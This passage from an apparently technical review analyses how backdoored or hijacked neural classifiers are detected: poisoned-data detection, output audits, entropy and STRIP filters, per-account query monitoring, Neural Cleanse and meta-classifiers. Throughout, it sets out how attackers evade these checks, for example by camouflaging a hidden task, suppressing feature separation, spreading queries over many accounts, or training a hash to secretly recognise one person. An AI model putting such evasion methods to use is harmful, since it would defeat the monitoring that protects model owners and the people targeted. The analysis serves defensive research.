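For example, suppose 10% of the examples are poisoned, and the clean and poisoned groups each have two normally distributed features with a variance of 1 in every direction. If the group means are 8 units apart, the condition holds, since $8^2 = 64$ is more than $6/0.1 = 60$. The overall variance is $1 + 0.09 \times 64 = 6.76$ along the line between the means and 1 perpendicular to it, so $v$ points along the line. The clean mean is 0.8 units from the overall mean, and the poisoned mean is 7.2 units away. A cut-off of 4 units, which is a score of 16, wrongly flags about 0.07% of the clean examples and misses about 0.07% of the poisoned ones.

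The condition is stricter than necessary. When the means are only 4 units apart, a cut-off of 2 units still catches about 95% of the poison and flags 6% of the clean examples. Tran and colleagues' measurements also fail to meet the condition. In one experiment, adding poisoned pictures to the 5,000 bird pictures in CIFAR-10 moved the average features by 6.2 units. If there were 500 poisoned pictures, as the paper's other figures suggest, the means were about 68 units apart and $\|\Delta\|^2$ was about 4,600. The clean birds' largest variance was about 285, so the condition would require $\|\Delta\|^2$ to be about 18,800.

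The method still removed most of the poisoned pictures. When the network was a ResNet and one CIFAR-10 class contained 500 poisoned pictures, at most 7 remained after the removal step, though one run with a VGG network left 23. With a ResNet and 250 poisoned pictures, most runs left few or none, but the worst left 57, a detection rate of 77%. The backdoor in that run was weak and worked on only 74% of marked pictures. Retraining reduced this to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean model.

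The algorithm also removes many clean pictures. The owner doesn't know which class contains poison, so the algorithm removes the same number of pictures from every class, one and a half times the most poisoned pictures the owner expects in a class. If the owner expects at most 500, it removes 750 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in total. When only one class is poisoned, at least 7,000 of these are clean, a false positive rate of 14%. Removing them hardly changed the retrained models' accuracy on ordinary pictures. But removal is weak evidence that a particular picture is poisoned, because fewer than 7% of the removed pictures are.

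### Making the difference appear during training

Both methods train the model normally and depend on the poison standing out afterwards. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out that the owner controls the training and can arrange it to make the poison stand out. Their method, confusion training, needs a trusted reference set of perhaps 250 to 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

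The owner trains a model on two kinds of batches. Regular batches come from the suspect dataset and have a small weight in the loss. Confusion batches contain trusted pictures with random labels and have a large weight. The random labels keep the model from learning what a horse or a frog looks like. But the trusted pictures don't contain the trigger, so the model still learns to connect the trigger with its label. After training, the model gets most clean training examples wrong and most poisoned ones right, so the owner flags the examples whose labels it predicts correctly.

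Agreement alone would be a crude test because a ten-class model that guesses at random still matches one clean label in ten. The resulting false positive rate of about 10% would be too high if there were few planted pictures.

The researchers tested confusion training on 14 backdoor attacks and four datasets, including one of malware, and report that it did better than 14 other defences. The method should in principle also work on a hijack, because the trusted pictures contain no disguised digits and so don't contradict the link between a hidden 7 and the label "horse". But the model would have to learn to read ten digits from batches with little weight, which is much harder than learning to recognise a white square.

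### The dispute over separation

In their 2022 paper on latent separability, Qi and colleagues confirmed that the features of poisoned and clean examples separate under a wide range of existing attacks, but showed that an adversary who can only add training examples can suppress this separation. The backdoor still works, accuracy on ordinary pictures barely falls, and detectors that rely on separation perform poorly. In 2018, Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way for an adversary to evade activation clustering, one such detector, without controlling the training.

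Feature-based detection was already known to fail against attacks less deliberately designed to defeat it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on its own attack, in which the trigger isn't visible in the training images. The method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers had given the detector the correct class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features of poisoned and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

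Silhouette scores can also cause false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calculated them for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. This was not a direct test of finding planted training examples, because the models had learned from clean data and the researchers found the triggers afterwards. Still, the high scores of clean sets suggest that a fixed threshold could flag clean data as poisoned.

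Low poison rates also weaken the signal. The extra variance is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so it is about nine times smaller at 1% poison than at 10%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which revisits the method for code models, reports attacks that succeed every time with 1% poison.

One way defenders have replied to the objection is by using better cluster analysis. Qi and colleagues themselves describe an earlier attack that reduced the separation, but its inventors could still identify the poisoned examples perfectly this way. Another reply is confusion training, which tries to create a difference in behaviour instead of relying on an existing one. Its tests included the evasive attacks from the latent-separability paper.

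*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that detecting backdoors is an ill-defined problem without assumptions, so every defence has to make some. That is a fair reason to use separation as a working assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Finding two clear clusters is informative, but finding none rules out only the attacks that would have produced them. It is also unclear whether an adversary could hide the clusters while teaching the model a whole second task, since the evasive attacks taught it only a single response.

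### When half of every class is planted

Hijacking produces a strong signal because it needs so many poisoned examples. Even the smallest set of planted digits that worked for Chameleon makes up about 17% of each CIFAR-10 class, which is within the range where Chen and colleagues' clustering worked well. Salem and colleagues planted 40,000 pictures in their main experiments, which puts 4,000 planted pictures alongside 5,000 genuine ones in each class, a share of about 44%.

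In the numerical example, suppose the means are still 8 units apart but 44% of the examples are poisoned. The variance along the line between them rises from 6.8 to 16.8, so $v$ is even easier to find. But the overall mean is now close to the midpoint, with the clean mean 3.5 units away on one side and the poisoned mean 4.5 units away on the other. Squaring the distance removes the information about which side an example is on, so the two groups get similar scores. With the same cut-off of 4 units, the method flags 32% of the clean examples and misses 32% of the poisoned ones.

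This still satisfies Tran and colleagues' formal condition, which tolerates errors of up to 44% on each side when 44% of the examples are poisoned. Removing one and a half times as many examples as were poisoned would discard about two thirds of the class. About a fifth of the remaining examples would still be poisoned, more than the 17% that was enough to teach digits.

The score can be fixed by leaving out the squaring. The projections in this example then form two clearly separate groups, one on each side of zero. The owner still has to decide which group is genuine, and can't do so by relative size, because with faces as the second task the smaller group may well be the genuine one. Forty thousand faces in eight classes average 5,000 per label, the same as the number of genuine pictures. Because the face classes are unequal in size, at least one label must contain more planted pictures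 than genuine ones.

A few trusted examples would show which group is clean. If the owner takes 20 photographs of horses and runs them through the model, nearly all should fall in that group.

Reclassification also needs adjusting. The owner would have to remove the suspect clusters from all ten classes at once, because otherwise the new model would still learn to respond to hidden digits. A new model trained without those clusters would classify the removed pictures by what they appear to show. If the covers are random, about one in ten pictures would get its own label, and about as many would get each of the other labels. That puts $l/p$ close to 1, which is the default threshold. The share of pictures that get their own label is a better guide here, since 10% is far below 57%, the lowest figure for a clean cluster.

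Adverse Chameleon may make its pictures easier to find. Its loss rewards features that are close to the plain face's and far from the cover's. By the triangle inequality, the two feature terms together have a lower limit:

$$\|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|_1 - \|F(x_c) - F(x_o)\|_1 \ge -\|F(x_h) - F(x_o)\|_1$$

The disguised picture $x_c$ reaches this limit if its features equal those of the undisguised face $x_h$, or lie beyond them as seen from the cover $x_o$. Judged by these terms alone, the ideal disguised face therefore has features in the network $F$ like those of a plain face, even though the pictures around it show animals and vehicles. An owner could look for such features without trusting the hijacked model, because $F$ was MobileNetV2, which anyone can download. The effect seems to carry over to other networks, since the extra term raised second-task accuracy in a ResNet-18 by 8 points.

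This is an inference, because Salem and colleagues ran no feature-based detector on either attack. The visual loss pulls the picture back towards the cover, which may also pull its features back. The closest thing to a test is the class-centre filter that Zhang and colleagues tried on their own attack, which disabled the second task but greatly reduced performance on the original one. This suggests that both planted examples and many clean ones can be measurably far from their class.

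### What a feature plot can show

Shi and colleagues concluded that an owner could not use features to tell the pictures in their Osmosis Distillation attack from benign ones. They took the features from the hijacked model's last hidden layer for a benign distilled dataset and a poisoned one, and plotted both with t-SNE. The points from the two datasets were thoroughly mixed, both when digits were hidden in CIFAR-10 and when a 100-class task was hidden in CIFAR-100.

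t-SNE reduces many features to two coordinates for plotting, arranging the points so that close neighbours in the full data stay close together. It isn't designed to preserve every direction in which two groups differ, and a consistent difference can be too small to change which points are neighbours.

For example, suppose there are 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the planted pictures average 0.2 higher on each. The average squared distance is 1,024 between two clean pictures and about 1,044 between a clean and a planted one. Both distances have a standard deviation of about 64 across pairs, so the neighbourhoods are thoroughly mixed, and a t-SNE plot would probably look mixed too. But the small differences combine into a shift in one direction, and along that direction the two group means are 4.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them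 misclassifies only about 1% of each group.

The features in the Osmosis Distillation attack may not differ in this way, but the plot doesn't rule out that they do. Shi and colleagues did not run a proper test, which would be to train a classifier to distinguish the benign pictures from the poisoned ones, apply it to pictures it hadn't seen, and report the detection rate and the false positive rate.

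Even if such a classifier worked, an owner would find it hard to use. Every picture in the downloaded dataset is planted, so the owner would need benign distilled datasets for comparison. The owner could make some from CIFAR-10, which is public, but different distillation methods probably affect the features differently. To limit false alarms, the owner would have to compare the suspect dataset with benign ones made by several methods, ideally including the one its publisher claims to have used.

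## Testing the model's outputs and watching its queries

An owner without the training data can still test the model by giving it inputs and reading its answers. How much this test can reveal depends on what the auditor (the owner or someone the owner hires) already knows about the second task.

### A normal test score

An auditor who suspects nothing in particular can only measure accuracy on the original task. The digit attack by Salem and colleagues lowered it by half a point on CIFAR-10, to 89.2%. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a half-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a gap that small with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would take about 47,000 test pictures for each model. The auditor would also need a clean model for comparison, and two clean models can also differ by half a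 point.

Ordinary choices in training can affect accuracy more than a hijack does. In another of Salem and colleagues' experiments, a hijacked CIFAR-10 model scored 95.2%, well above the clean model in the main experiments, probably because it started from pretrained weights. A clumsy attack is easier to notice. When the adversary had only ten cover pictures for hiding faces, accuracy on the original task fell to 82.4%, but the model also scored only 44.7% on the second task.

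The score can even rise if the test set comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose a sixth of the pictures in a pool are planted, and the owner randomly sets some of the pool aside for testing. The hijacked model matches the labels of 89.2% of the genuine test pictures and about 99% of the planted ones, for a total of 90.8%, which alone would give the owner no reason to worry. A model trained only on clean data would score about 76% on the same test, because it would match the planted labels only about one time in ten.

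Accuracy on a clean test set is an average over ordinary photographs, but the second task affects the answers to other inputs, such as disguised digits. A larger clean test set makes the average more precise but still contains none of those inputs.

### Guessing the second task

An auditor with a particular task in mind can test the classifier on it directly, which works if the adversary didn't disguise the task. The news classifier that Si and colleagues hijacked judged unedited film reviews with 91% accuracy, so an auditor who thought to try film reviews would have exposed it with a few dozen labelled ones.

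Chameleon also evades the same test. The hijacked models classified only about 10% of plain digits correctly, which is chance. A CIFAR-10 model that Salem and colleagues hijacked to classify faces scored below 20% on plain faces, where guessing among the eight possible answers would score 12.5%.

These tests used the adversary's own code for translating labels, which an auditor wouldn't have. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten digits with ten object labels, but the auditor can find the best pairing from a table of how often each digit gets each label. That pairing will look better than chance on any model, partly by luck and partly because clean networks already separate digits to some extent, as the SnatchML experiments showed. The auditor therefore has to choose the pairing on one set of digits, measure its accuracy on another, and do the same with clean models for comparison.

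A better test would use disguised digits. The auditor could train a Camouflager using the owner's photographs and a public network such as MobileNetV2, as Salem and colleagues did, and submit the digits it disguises to the model. If the model responded to them as it does to the adversary's pictures, twenty would be enough to distinguish 99% accuracy from 10%. Nobody seems to have tried this. Salem and colleagues showed that one Camouflager works against several models, but a model hijacked with one Camouflager may not respond to images from another, because each could leave different traces.

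An auditor testing the model's outputs for a second task would have to guess what that task is. Digits and celebrity faces are obvious candidates because researchers use them, but a real adversary could choose any task with few enough classes.

### What 3,000 silent probes rule out

An auditor with no particular task in mind can send a wide variety of inputs and look for strange answers. If none turns up, simple probability gives a limit on how common strange answers can be. Let $q$ be the share of the auditor's possible probes that would produce one. The chance that $n$ independent probes all miss is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that still has a 5% chance of escaping notice satisfies

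$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. If 3,000 probes produce no strange answers, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such probes would produce one.

The 0.1% limit applies only to probes drawn from the same source as the auditor's. If that source is a collection of animal photographs, the 0.1% is a share of animal photographs. The limit doesn't cover pictures that only the adversary's Camouflager can make, even if the auditor tests a million more animal photographs.

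Testing with random noise is also unlikely to reveal a hidden task. The "hen" backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted responds to a pattern of nine pixels, or 27 colour values. Each value has 256 possible levels, so a picture of random noise has about one chance in $10^{65}$ of containing the exact pattern at a given position. A network will tolerate some deviation, but even if each value only had to fall in the correct half of its range, only about one random picture in 134 million would match at that position. Researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some planted changes can't be found with any feasible number of queries.

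The rule works well for accidental faults, because users' pictures resemble the auditor's and a fault that affects fewer than 0.1% of them will rarely matter. But an adversary who uses a second task chooses the inputs and can send only disguised digits, so the harm doesn't depend on how rare those inputs are among the auditor's probes.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a strange answer. But a hijacked classifier labels a disguised 7 as "horse", which is an ordinary label, and even a clean CIFAR-10 model mislabels about one photograph in ten. One odd label therefore does not prove hijacking. The auditor would have to check whether the model makes more errors than clean models do, which takes more probes.

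### A hash that recognises one person

The same problem arises when the auditor guesses the kind of task correctly but not its exact target. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built an image-matching model that secretly recognises one person (*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*). The model computes a perceptual hash, a short list of numbers (256 here) that should stay almost the same when someone crops or re-saves a picture. Governments have considered requiring messaging services to use such hashes for client-side scanning, in which a phone checks each outgoing picture against a database of hashes of known illegal images before encrypting it.

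In Jain and colleagues' scenario, the adversary is the supplier of the hash model. The supplier trains the model, so this isn't model hijacking through poisoned data, and a messaging service that checked its own data would find nothing wrong. The service is still the model owner in the sense that it is responsible for the model's use.

The supplier trains the model on two losses at once:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{copies}} + w\,L_{\text{faces}}$$

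Both losses pull together the hashes of pictures that share a label and push other hashes apart. For $L_{\text{copies}}$, each picture shares its label only with edited copies of itself. For $L_{\text{faces}}$, the supplier gives all photographs of the target one label and every other photograph its own label, even when two show the same person. The model therefore learns to match new photographs of the target and not to match photographs of anyone else.

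Jain and colleagues trained ten of these models, each with 100 photographs of a different target person, and compared them with ten models trained only to find copies. The table gives medians.

| Measurement | Copies only | Hidden second task |
|---|---|---|
| Copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of reported copies that are real | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
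| New photographs of other people matched | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The last row explains why tests with other faces fail. An auditor who suspected face recognition and tested the model on thousands of people would find that it matches them slightly less often than an honest model does. The supplier needs the model to recognise only one person. If the auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen people and the model recognises none of them, then by the rule of three it could still recognise up to 0.1% of the population, which is 60,000 people in a country of 60 million.

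The 67.2% match rate varied between targets, with an interquartile range of 18 points. A single model trained for all ten targets matched 51.3% of their new photographs and still found copies as well as before. The service also cannot remove the second task by requiring closer matches. At a stricter setting, where 99% of reported copies were real, the models still matched 65.5% of the target's photographs, while the share of copies they found fell to 32.3%.

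The scan can report the target only if the database contains a matching hash, and Jain and colleagues found that one was usually enough. An obvious photograph of the target might attract attention, so they slightly altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the target's. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. The altered pictures had a median similarity to the originals of 0.98, where 1 means identical, so someone looking through the database would probably notice nothing. An auditor could blur each database picture a little and check whether its hash changes. A copy detector should normally give the blurred picture a matching hash, but it might not if the picture had been finely adjusted.

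Counting alarms wouldn't reveal the second task either. With a database of a million reference images, models without a hidden task wrongly reported about 2,870 of every million innocent pictures, and models with one wrongly reported about 2,770. Adding the target's hashes to the database raised the second figure by 0.3 per million.

Jain and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal features would reveal the second task. They compared hidden-layer values for ordinary copy-detection pictures with those for photographs of people other than the target, and the two looked similar. They conclude that this kind of inspection would not make an auditor suspicious. This is weak evidence that the task is well hidden, because they compared the values by eye and didn't include the target's face, the one input that should produce something unusual. It does show that an auditor can't simply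 look for features that respond to faces in general.

The paper doesn't claim that the second task is undetectable. An auditor who suspected that a particular person was a target could check whether a few new photographs of that person match one the model had already hashed. If each photograph matches 67.2% of the time and the results are independent, three new photographs would give at least one match 96% of the time, compared with about 4% for a model without the second task. A dissident who fears being a target could therefore run a fairly good test with a few photographs, if given access to the model.

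### How confident the answers are

The adversary must eventually send the inputs that the auditor can't guess. An owner who runs the service can examine them as they arrive, even without knowing the second task. This doesn't help someone who publishes a model for others to download, because the adversary can then run it privately.

One possible warning sign is an unusual level of confidence. Entropy measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability over the classes:

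$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 bits when one class gets all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten classes share it equally. The picture from the first example, with 84% for cat and 11% for dog, has an entropy of about 0.9 bits. An entropy filter rejects queries whose entropy is above or below some threshold. The owner can use this filter even if the service returns only labels, since the owner can still see the probabilities.

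Salem and colleagues plotted the entropy of clean and camouflaged pictures for two models, one hijacked with digits and the other with faces. The distributions overlapped for both models, and the researchers concluded that a filter would have a high false positive rate, though they didn't calculate it. The overlap isn't surprising, since a successful hijack should make the model confident about camouflaged pictures as well as clean ones.

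Clean pictures are enough to set the filter's false positive rate, but the owner would need camouflaged ones to learn how many malicious queries it would catch. Their further objection, that the owner would need camouflaged examples to choose a threshold, is therefore only partly right.

A confidence filter can catch few attacks even when confidence carries information. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on language models that sort news articles, after adding text to the articles to change the answer. On four of five systems, a manipulated answer had lower confidence than a clean one in 86% to 90% of comparisons. But with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of clean answers, the filter missed 51% to 70% of the successful attacks of one simple type on three of the systems. These attacks were prompt injections, which change a model's input and involve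 no poisoned training data, so the numbers don't apply to hijacking.

### Disturbing the picture on purpose

The STRIP defence, designed for backdoors, also uses entropy, but it alters each query first. The owner blends the picture with each of several others and measures the entropy of the model's answers. Blending a picture of a frog with a truck, a ship and a cat should produce varied and uncertain answers. If the picture contains a white square that forces the label "airplane", the square may survive every blend and keep the answer the same. Unusually low entropy therefore suggests a trigger.

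Shi and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 model that they had also trained to recognize digits, using their Osmosis Distillation attack. The entropy distributions of attack and benign pictures largely overlapped. They report no detection rate or false positive rate, but the overlap suggests that STRIP would detect the attack poorly. They attribute the overlap to blending, which destroys the fine detail that makes up the hidden digits. The model then becomes as uncertain about these pictures as about any others.

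The explanation is plausible and probably applies to Chameleon too, since STRIP looks for something strong enough to dominate every blend. However, Shi and colleagues describe blending the distilled training pictures, each made of four patches. An adversary querying the model later could send a single disguised picture instead, and it isn't clear that Shi and colleagues tested single pictures.

If the hidden detail is so fragile, the owner could try to remove it. Salem and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. They passed every query through the autoencoder before sending it to the hijacked model. Second-task accuracy fell to 11.1% for digits and 18.4% for faces, close to guessing. But original-task accuracy also fell, by 37.2 points to about 52% for the model hijacked with digits, and by 41.6 points to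 about 44% for the one hijacked with faces. Both are too low for an owner to accept.

Part of this loss may be avoidable. The models were trained on sharp photographs but then had to classify rebuilt ones. If the owner also passed the training pictures through the autoencoder, the model could adapt to rebuilt pictures, and the hidden digits might be removed before the model could learn them. Salem and colleagues mention denoising both training and test pictures, but in the experiment they describe, they denoised only the queries.

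The owner could also keep the original answer and use the denoised one only as a check. If the two labels differ, the system raises an alarm. Salem and colleagues didn't test this, but their accuracy figures limit how well it could work. Let $a$ be the accuracy before denoising and $b$ the accuracy after it. The labels must differ whenever exactly one of them is correct, and can't differ when both are. Therefore

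$$|a-b| \;\le\; \text{share of labels that change} \;\le\; 1 - \max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

For disguised pictures, the share of labels that change is the detection rate. For clean pictures, it is the false positive rate.

| Second task | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 88–90% | 37–59% |
| Faces | 55–100% | 42–70% |

A false positive rate of at least 37% makes the alarm useless for single queries. If 1% of queries were malicious, at most about 2% of the alarms would be correct. A gentler denoiser would disturb fewer clean pictures but would probably also leave more of the hidden digits intact. Li and colleagues found this trade-off in their HijackFL experiments when they compared a model's answers before and after simplifying the picture, although they used a clean model.

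The alarm looks more useful over many queries from one account. If an account sends 100 disguised digits, about 88 of the labels should change, compared with at most 59 on average for an honest account. If the owner flags accounts with 75 or more changes, fewer than one honest account in 1,000 would be flagged and fewer than one malicious account in 1,000 would be missed. This assumes that queries are independent and that all honest users send pictures like those in CIFAR-10. A user with a bad camera might see far more labels change, so the owner would have to learn the normal range from real accounts.

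An adversary who knew about the check could try to evade it by adding a term to the Camouflager's loss rewarding features that survive denoising. This might force the Camouflager to make the hidden digits more visible, which would at least help anyone inspecting the training pictures.

### Watching whole accounts

Companies that sell access to classifiers have another reason to watch accounts. A customer can send many pictures, collect the labels and use both to train a copy of the model. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for this kind of theft.

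For each account, the detector keeps the internal features of the last few queries, 16 or 32 in the main tests, and groups them by the label the model gave. It then compares each group with the training pictures of that class. Let $\mu_c^r$ and $\Sigma_c^r$ be the mean and covariance of the training features in class $c$, and $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$ those of the account's queries. The difference for that class is

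$$d_c = \|\mu_c^r - \mu_c^a\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\big(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a\big)^{1/2}\Big]$$

The first term is large when the queries lie in the wrong place, and the second is large when their spread is wrong. The account's score is the average of $d_c$ over its queries. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service returns random labels, which make a stolen copy useless and would do the same to a second task. The check adds less than 5 milliseconds to a query.

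Mei and colleagues tested a detector that combines 16 weak signals on a CIFAR-10 model. They used CIFAR-10 test pictures as honest queries and CIFAR-100 pictures as a thief's. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the honest queries, the detector missed 0.03% of the thief's, while checking the confidence of each query separately missed 34%. When the honest queries were instead pictures from STL-10, which differ somewhat from the training data, the detector missed 5.7% and the confidence check missed 58%.

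Mei and colleagues evaluated the detector only against model theft, and it may do worse against hijacking. It relies on honest queries resembling the training data more than malicious ones do, but a hijacked model's training data includes disguised digits. If 17% of the "horse" pictures are planted, the class mean shifts 17% of the way towards the planted group. The first term of $d_c$ would still be about 24 times as large for an account that sends only disguised digits as for an honest one. At 44%, the share in Salem and colleagues' main experiments, it would be only 1.6 times as large. An owner with a trusted reference set could avoid this problem by calculating the means and covariances from that set.

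The detector's allowance for harmless changes may also help the hijacker. The detector moves each query's features towards the centre of the class the model predicts, and moves them further when the model is confident. A thief's pictures often don't fit any class, so their features hardly move, but the features of a disguised 7 that the model confidently labels "horse" would move as far as those of a real horse.

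A malicious customer can also hide bad queries among good ones. Mei and colleagues argue that a model thief has too few normal-looking pictures to do this, which is reasonable for someone trying to copy a model without its training data. But a hijacker already has suitable pictures, the covers, and can send some of them unaltered.

An even simpler way to evade detection is to spread the queries over many accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this on PRADA, an older detector that checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution. PRADA caught 46% of the malicious queries when they came from one account and none when they came from many, because no account sent enough queries to start the test. Pooling the queries of all accounts raised the figure to 83%. When the attackers then mixed in so much harmless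 traffic that only 1% of their queries were malicious, only about 1% of the alarms were correct, which is no better than flagging queries at random.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested neither D-ADD nor hijacking. D-ADD has no minimum number of queries, but it fills each new account's record with features from the training set, so an account that sends only two or three queries would still look mostly honest. Spreading queries across accounts may also suit a hijacker better than someone stealing the model, because training a copy takes thousands of answers, while an adversary who wants to make the owner appear responsible for an unethical service might need only a few dozen. Parasitic computing requires a steady stream of queries, so it is easier to notice.

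An owner could also search the combined logs of all accounts for repeated covers, without knowing anything about the second task. If an adversary hides hundreds of digits in the same photograph of a frog, the logs will contain hundreds of nearly identical images with up to ten different labels. Honest users sometimes send the same picture many times, but the model should nearly always give it the same label. None of these papers tests such a search, and the adversary can avoid it by using a new cover for every query.

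## Examining a trained model without its training data

Someone who downloads a model gets its weights but usually not its training data. Without that data, they can't use activation clustering or spectral signatures, which both need the training examples. But an auditor with the weights can calculate how changing any pixel of the input would change the output. The auditor can use this to search for suspicious inputs far more efficiently than by trying inputs at random.

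### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for backdoors by finding, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to any picture, then checking whether one of these patterns is unusually small. Suppose a white square in the corner makes a classifier label any picture "airplane". Changing a few pixels is then enough to produce that label, whereas making the classifier label any picture "truck" should take a much larger change.

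A pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it completely). Applying the pattern to a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each label $t$, the software minimises the following quantity over a set $X$ of clean pictures, where $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the usual loss:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

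The first term falls as more pictures get the label $t$, and the second falls as the mask covers less of the picture. The software adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the pattern gives more than 99% of the pictures the label $t$. The size of the pattern is the sum of the mask values, so a pattern that completely replaces a 4 × 4 square has size 16. The clean pictures don't have to come from the training set.

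Suppose the search on a CIFAR-10 classifier finds these ten sizes.

| Label | Pattern size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 18 | 47 | 4.9 |
| Automobile | 71 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Bird | 62 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Cat | 55 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Deer | 66 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 58 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Frog | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 69 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Ship | 75 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Truck | 80 | 15 | 1.6 |

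The median size is 65. The median of the ten distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 6.5. The anomaly index of a label with pattern size $s$ is

$$\text{index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. For "airplane" the index is $47 / 9.64 = 4.9$. Wang and colleagues flag any label whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, so the auditor would conclude that the model has a backdoor leading to "airplane".

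All six backdoored models tested, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. In the four models with a white square as the trigger, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the square. In the other two, made with an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons, the pattern appeared elsewhere and was much smaller than the real trigger (311 against 3,481 in one case). A reconstructed pattern is therefore evidence that the model has a shortcut, but it may not look like the adversary's trigger.

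The threshold of 2 is rather low. If sizes are normally distributed, a clean label has about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, so a clean ten-class model would have roughly a one in five chance of raising a false alarm. None of the clean models raised one, but only five were tested. In a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 clean labels along with the backdoored one.

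### False shortcuts and crowded models

Later tests of Neural Cleanse were less favourable. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), Xu, Wang and colleagues ran it on hundreds of clean and backdoored models. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. With small square triggers and a single target label, the kind of backdoor the method was designed for, the AUC was 92% for digit classifiers but only 54% for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

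Unsuitable settings may explain part of the difference, but clean models also have shortcuts. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find an almost perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable output. The search can also settle on a mediocre pattern and miss a real trigger.

The method can also miss backdoors that target many labels, because the index compares each label with the others in the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that most labels are clean. If every size in the table fell by half, the median and the distances would halve too, and every index would stay the same. In their tests, the method could handle triggers for up to 3 of 10 digits. With traffic signs, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had triggers. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel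 Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a maximum index of 1.65 for a CIFAR-10 backdoor with many target labels and 1.32 for a clean model, both below the threshold.

The search itself still worked in the traffic-sign models with many affected labels. Wang and colleagues found that the patterns for those labels were all smaller than the patterns for clean labels, and that a person could recognise the triggers in them. An auditor with several clean models of the same design could compare each label's pattern size with its usual size in those models, which would reveal a shortcut even if every label had one.

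### Learning what altered models look like

Xu and colleagues' method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, classifies whole models as clean or backdoored without reconstructing a trigger. It trains thousands of small "shadow" models, half of them clean and half with backdoors, then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. The shadow models don't have to be accurate. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they learned from only 2% of the training data and reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models under test.

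The meta-classifier sees each model $f$ through its answers to $k$ queries, joined into one list:

$$R(f) = \big[\, f(x_1) \,\|\, f(x_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, f(x_k) \,\big]$$

With ten queries and ten classes, that makes 100 numbers. The queries start as random noise. During training, the software adjusts both the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$ and the queries themselves to reduce the classification loss over the shadow models:

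$$\min_{\theta,\; x_1,\dots,x_k} \; \sum_i L\big(\mathrm{META}(R(f_i);\theta),\, b_i\big)$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if shadow model $f_i$ has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The queries therefore become inputs that clean and backdoored models respond to differently. Adjusting the queries requires the weights of the shadow models, which the auditor has, but testing a suspect model requires only its outputs on the ten queries. For digit classifiers, all the training took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each test then took less than 3 milliseconds.

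The shadow backdoors varied in size, position, colour, transparency and poison rate, but each led to a single label. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 models, with AUC in per cent. The shadow models did not include the last three kinds of backdoor.

| Backdoor under test | Neural Cleanse | Meta-classifier, clean and backdoored shadows | Meta-classifier, clean shadows only |
|---|---|---|---|
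| Small patch, one target label | 54 | 92 | 64 |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | 57 | 95 | 74 |
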